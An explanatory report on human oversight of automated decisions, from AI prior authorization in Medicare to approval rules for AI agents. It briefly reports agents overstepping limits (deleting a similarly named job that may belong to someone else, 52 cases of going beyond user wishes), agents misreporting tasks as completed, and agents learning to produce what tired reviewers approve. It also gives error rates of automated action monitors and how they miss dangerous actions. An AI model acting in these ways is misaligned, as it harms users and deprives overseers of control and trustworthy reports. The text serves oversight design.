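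Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes about 1,000 pages of government records that include reports of harm to patients. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the records by suing CMS. Complaints and warning letters cannot show how common such harm was, and two contractors blamed a rushed start. But a rule that protects people only from refusals still lets a company keep them waiting for a decision.

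WISeR's future is uncertain. A House committee voted in June to cut off its funding, but a Senate resolution to repeal it failed in July by 46 votes to 50. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

### A signature is not a review

A doctor can satisfy all these rules with a click, and Arizona's example shows how little the signature itself matters. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that in September 2025 the state stopped requiring medical directors to sign refusals of advance approval, though insurers must still record which director was responsible. The state then began to require individual review with independent judgement, which is the right requirement but much harder to check than a signature.

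None of the three states sets a minimum time for each file, and a minimum would be too crude, since some refusals are obvious. Records are more promising. An insurer can log when the reviewer opened the file, which documents they looked at and how often they overruled the system. An average of 1.2 seconds per file is too short to review someone's medical history. Texas lets its insurance regulator audit a reviewer's use of automated systems at any time, so the regulator could ask for such a log without waiting for a patient to sue.

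The insurer still has to test its reviewers with planted errors, because a log cannot show that a reviewer thought independently, and a slow reviewer can defer to the machine as easily as a fast one.

### Who gets the fast yes

Automatic approval can discriminate even if the system never refuses anyone. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups have valid claims. The system approves 90% of the first group's claims in one day but only 70% of the second's, and handlers approve the rest after 15 days. The average wait is 2.4 days in the first group and 5.2 days in the second, and three times as many people in the second group wait the full 15 days. Comparing refusal rates would not reveal this difference, because every claim in both groups is eventually approved.

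Those two weeks may matter a great deal to a family with a hole in its roof. The insurer should therefore compare how quickly it approves claims from different groups, as well as how often it refuses them. California's law comes closest to dealing with this, because it forbids the software to *delay* care on medical grounds and forbids discrimination in its use. Read strictly, the ban on delay might even cover putting doubtful requests in a slow queue for a doctor, which is the usual way of complying with the law. A more sensible reading is that the insurer may send requests to a doctor but has to employ enough doctors to meet the law's deadlines of five business days for most requests and 72 hours for urgent ones.

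### Reviewers who come to expect refusals

A handler who sees only the claims that the system flags for refusal learns that most of those refusals are correct. If 4,800 of 6,000 proposed refusals are correct, a handler who agrees every time is right in 80% of cases, but 1,200 people wrongly lose their money. Psychologists have found a related effect in visual searches such as baggage screening, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones. An immigration lawyer raised the same worry about Canadian visa officers.

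Hiding the system's proposal does little good if a file's presence in the queue reveals it, so the insurer also has to add claims that the system would approve. If it adds 2,000 of these and they are all valid, the share of claims in the queue that deserve payment rises from 20% to 40%, and a handler can no longer infer the answer from a file's presence.

This requires a third more reviewing. Making the 2,000 customers wait for a handler would be unfair, so the insurer can pay them at once and leave the payment off the handler's screen. If a handler then wants to refuse a claim already paid, either the handler is being too harsh or the system has overpaid, and a second handler can find out which.

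## Human approval of single actions by AI agents

A rule that sends refusals to a person for review works well when the system's job ends with one proposal. But an AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a customer database or a payment system. If a claims manager tells an agent to settle a €4,000 roof claim, it may take two hundred actions, such as opening photographs, looking up wind speeds, comparing the roofer's prices and correcting its own notes. Nearly all of these are harmless, but one may send money to the wrong account.

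Labelling the whole agent high-risk does not help a handler decide which steps to review. Settling the claim by hand would be quicker than approving all two hundred steps. A rule for human approval therefore has to classify individual actions, even though EU law would still classify an agent and its linked tools as one system.

### Criteria for requiring approval

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, has published guidance on this. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates what an agent is able to do from how freely it decides. An agent that can only read a database cannot damage it, however freely it plans. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement:

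- A person approves every action.
- A person approves significant steps, such as any payment.
- A person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.
- Nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may audit the actions later.

IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as opening a system outside the agent's normal work, and for any action the user has asked to approve. Access to outside systems adds to an agent's risk, because the agent could leak data to them or disrupt them.

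AI developers use similar criteria. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, describes an agent that could shop online. OpenAI sorted the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the harm, and required confirmation for steps such as financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Tencent's coding agent reads files without asking, but by default it asks before it edits them, runs commands or contacts an outside network.

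Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that can edit files within a project without asking, because programmers can restore earlier versions. By default, Anthropic blocks more than twenty kinds of action, including destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

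Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, scored its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. Its agent handles 60% of them without an engineer, including password resets. It diagnoses the problem in another 30%, but an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos counts the first group as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If the agent gives a new password to an impostor, staff can undo the reset in a minute, but they cannot undo what the impostor has already read.

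### The storm claim, one action at a time

Suppose the agent reads the claim file, drafts a letter to the homeowner, changes the bank account on the customer's record because of a request in an email, and sends the €4,000.

| Criterion | Reads the file | Drafts the letter | Changes the bank detail | Sends the payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to reverse | No | No | Only after a payment | Yes |
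| Reaches beyond the claim's own files | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moves money | No | No | No | Yes |
| Changes sensitive data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Affects people outside the insurer | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent can read and draft without approval under all five criteria. Reading exposes personal data, but restricting the agent to this one claim protects the homeowner better than having a handler approve every file it opens. Sending the letter would be a separate action that needs approval, because nobody can take back a letter the homeowner has read.

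The payment meets more criteria than the change of bank details, but the change may be more dangerous. A rule based only on money would let the change through, and a rule based on reversibility might too, since anyone can type the old number back in. But if the email came from a fraudster, the agent will then send the payment to the fraudster's account. A handler who has to approve the payment sees the correct name and amount, €4,000, and has no reason to object unless the request also shows that the account changed that morning.

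The insurer should therefore have a handler confirm any new account with the homeowner, using contact details already on file. The payment can follow the ordinary routing rule. If 5% of 100,000 claims involve a new account, handlers confirm 5,000 accounts instead of approving 100,000 payments.

IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear. "New account, requested by email today, €4,000 due" is more useful to a handler than a log of two hundred actions. IMDA also prefers building limits into the system to writing them into the agent's instructions, which the agent may not follow reliably. In this case, the database would not save a new account number until a handler had confirmed it. If no handler is available, IMDA advises blocking the action by default.

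### Approval fatigue

People who get many approval requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem developers call approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of the agent's permission requests; the company's earlier figure was 93%.

Such a rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, Codex, of which 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of those 720. If all its decisions were correct, a careful person would also have approved about 99% of them.

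An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the coding agent, and at one point replaced an ordinary permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. That does not explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

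Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some users who reject a plan probably want a different design, but they have evidently read it. A handler might review the agent's plan for a claim more carefully than two hundred separate steps. Reviewing the plan would not catch the change to the bank detail, though, if the agent decided to make it only after coming across the email.

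### Sorting risky from routine actions automatically

Anthropic and OpenAI now use a second AI system to decide which of an agent's actions can go ahead. Anthropic made this the default for new coding sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its other apps. Reading files and editing within the project need no check. Every other action first goes through a fast check that errs on the side of blocking, and any action flagged there goes through a slower, more careful check.

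If the system blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied seven actions. The agent found safer alternatives for four and asked the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

Blocking fewer harmless actions means missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic measured both error rates on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

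| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% |

If an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, the fast check alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss one or two dangerous ones. Adding the careful check would cut the needless blocks to about 40 but raise the number of missed dangerous actions to three or four. It therefore avoids nearly 400 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. If a needless block costs €1 in lost time, adding the careful check is worthwhile only when a missed action does less than about €400 of harm. Deleting a draft may do less harm than that, but sending €4,000 to a stranger does more. An insurer could reasonably use the fast check alone for anything that touches bank details and both checks elsewhere.

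The 17% is also uncertain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could be below 10% or close to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A user who asks an agent to clean something up has not necessarily agreed to permanent deletion.

Even so, the automatic check did far better than the testers. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers rejected only six that the check would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. People might do better if they saw three requests instead of hundreds, but the experiment did not test that.

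Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, which seem to include an insurer's customer database.

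### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

If a machine handles the routine approvals, the person gets only the difficult ones and may have become worse at judging them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that with current agent designs, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

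Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also following the agent's plan, approving its actions and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces text faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Reviewing plans is therefore a weaker safeguard than one would infer from the 39% rejection rate.

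Users also lose practice at the work itself, as pathologists may once AI takes over routine smears, and newcomers may never acquire the skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback. If they count a tired user's approval as a success, the agent can learn to produce whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Its output then becomes even harder to check properly.

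The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, but it covered only single sessions, so it cannot show whether skills fade over months. For the claim about skills, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other uses of AI and automation, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This is far from showing that claims handlers forget how to assess a roof. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk rather than something they have observed.

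They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that users rarely study them and may trust the agent more just because it gives an explanation.

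Their remedies include:

- setting clear limits on what the agent may do without approval, so that requests are rarer
- grouping related actions so that a person can review them together
- having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's
- scheduling breaks, rotating staff, and having them regularly do the task without AI
- keeping anyone who benefits from an approval out of the reviewer's role

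Like IMDA, they also suggest tracking whether reviewers get faster or reject fewer actions over time. But they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people should get fewer and better-chosen requests. They differ more on how to use the time this frees. Anthropic emphasises that agents can work longer without interruption and that programmers finish more. Mitchell and colleagues would use some of it to maintain people's skills. For an insurer, that could mean having each handler settle a few claims a week from start to finish without the agent. This takes little work compared with approving 100,000 payments, and seems worth doing even if the loss of skill is modest.

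### Setting limits before the agent starts

Even attentive reviewers can approve a series of actions that are each acceptable but add up to an unacceptable result. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and declines some meetings. The agent has a good reason for each refusal, such as a full calendar, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader cares about supervising students and would object to this pattern, but might have approved each refusal.

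Baum and colleagues propose adding anticipatory oversight, in which a person sets limits beforehand and revises them after looking at the results. The person writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the storm-claim agent, it might look like this:

- **Purposes:** settle valid claims quickly, but put accuracy before speed.
- **Boundaries:** read only the files for this claim, and pay no more than €5,000, to an account already on record.
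- **Considerations:** a family with a hole in its roof needs an answer soon, and a roofer who has inspected the damage deserves more weight than a guess from a photograph.
- **Triggers for asking a person:** a new bank account, a proposed refusal, or far more refusals in one valley than in the next.

A claims manager then compares a week's results with the agenda and changes whatever turned out to be too loose, too strict or missing.

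IMDA describes a simple version at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent can use, the limits on expenses and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, which is a much stronger control than a written instruction. The hardware can enforce these limits because they are numbers and lists, but it could not enforce a rule that requires judgment, such as weighing a roofer's estimate sensibly.

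Baum and colleagues therefore set three conditions. The agenda has to express reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, people have to be able to check the agent's record against it, and revisions have to take effect promptly and reliably. They doubt that current agents fully meet these conditions. In one study they cite, agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed, so a manager who read only those reports would have been misled. They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control when an organisation produces the paperwork but changes nothing.

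### Whether limits set beforehand count as effective oversight

An agent that decides on public benefits would have to meet the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the article assumes an overseer can understand what the system is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it, which is difficult with agents. Emergency shutdowns rely on someone having foreseen what should trigger them. Reversing an action requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once a payment has left the account.

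Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight compatible with Article 14. In their view, inspecting the agent's record helps overseers monitor the agent, a readable agenda helps them interpret its output, and revisions, triggers and built-in limits help them override or stop it. Article 14 also ties oversight measures to the system's risks and autonomy, which leaves room for different arrangements.

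This reading seems right as long as someone can step in when the limits require it. The abilities to override and stop a system apply while it is running, so limits that nobody can act on while the agent works would probably fall short. For irreversible actions, the review also has to be triggered beforehand, since the power to override a payment is of little use once it has been made. Somebody also has to keep revising the limits, or they are only part of the system's design. The duty does not apply yet, so no court has tested any of this.

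Baum and colleagues think organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if effective oversight requires these conditions and the agent cannot meet them. They leave open whether using it anyway would break the law, because that depends on the case.

Limits set beforehand are less likely to satisfy laws that require a person to take part in each decision. Suppose the agent refuses the roof claim under rules that a manager approved last month. The manager has never considered this homeowner's case, so the refusal would probably count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. California's rule that a clinician must consider each patient before care is refused raises the same problem. In such cases the agenda must make every proposed refusal trigger human review.
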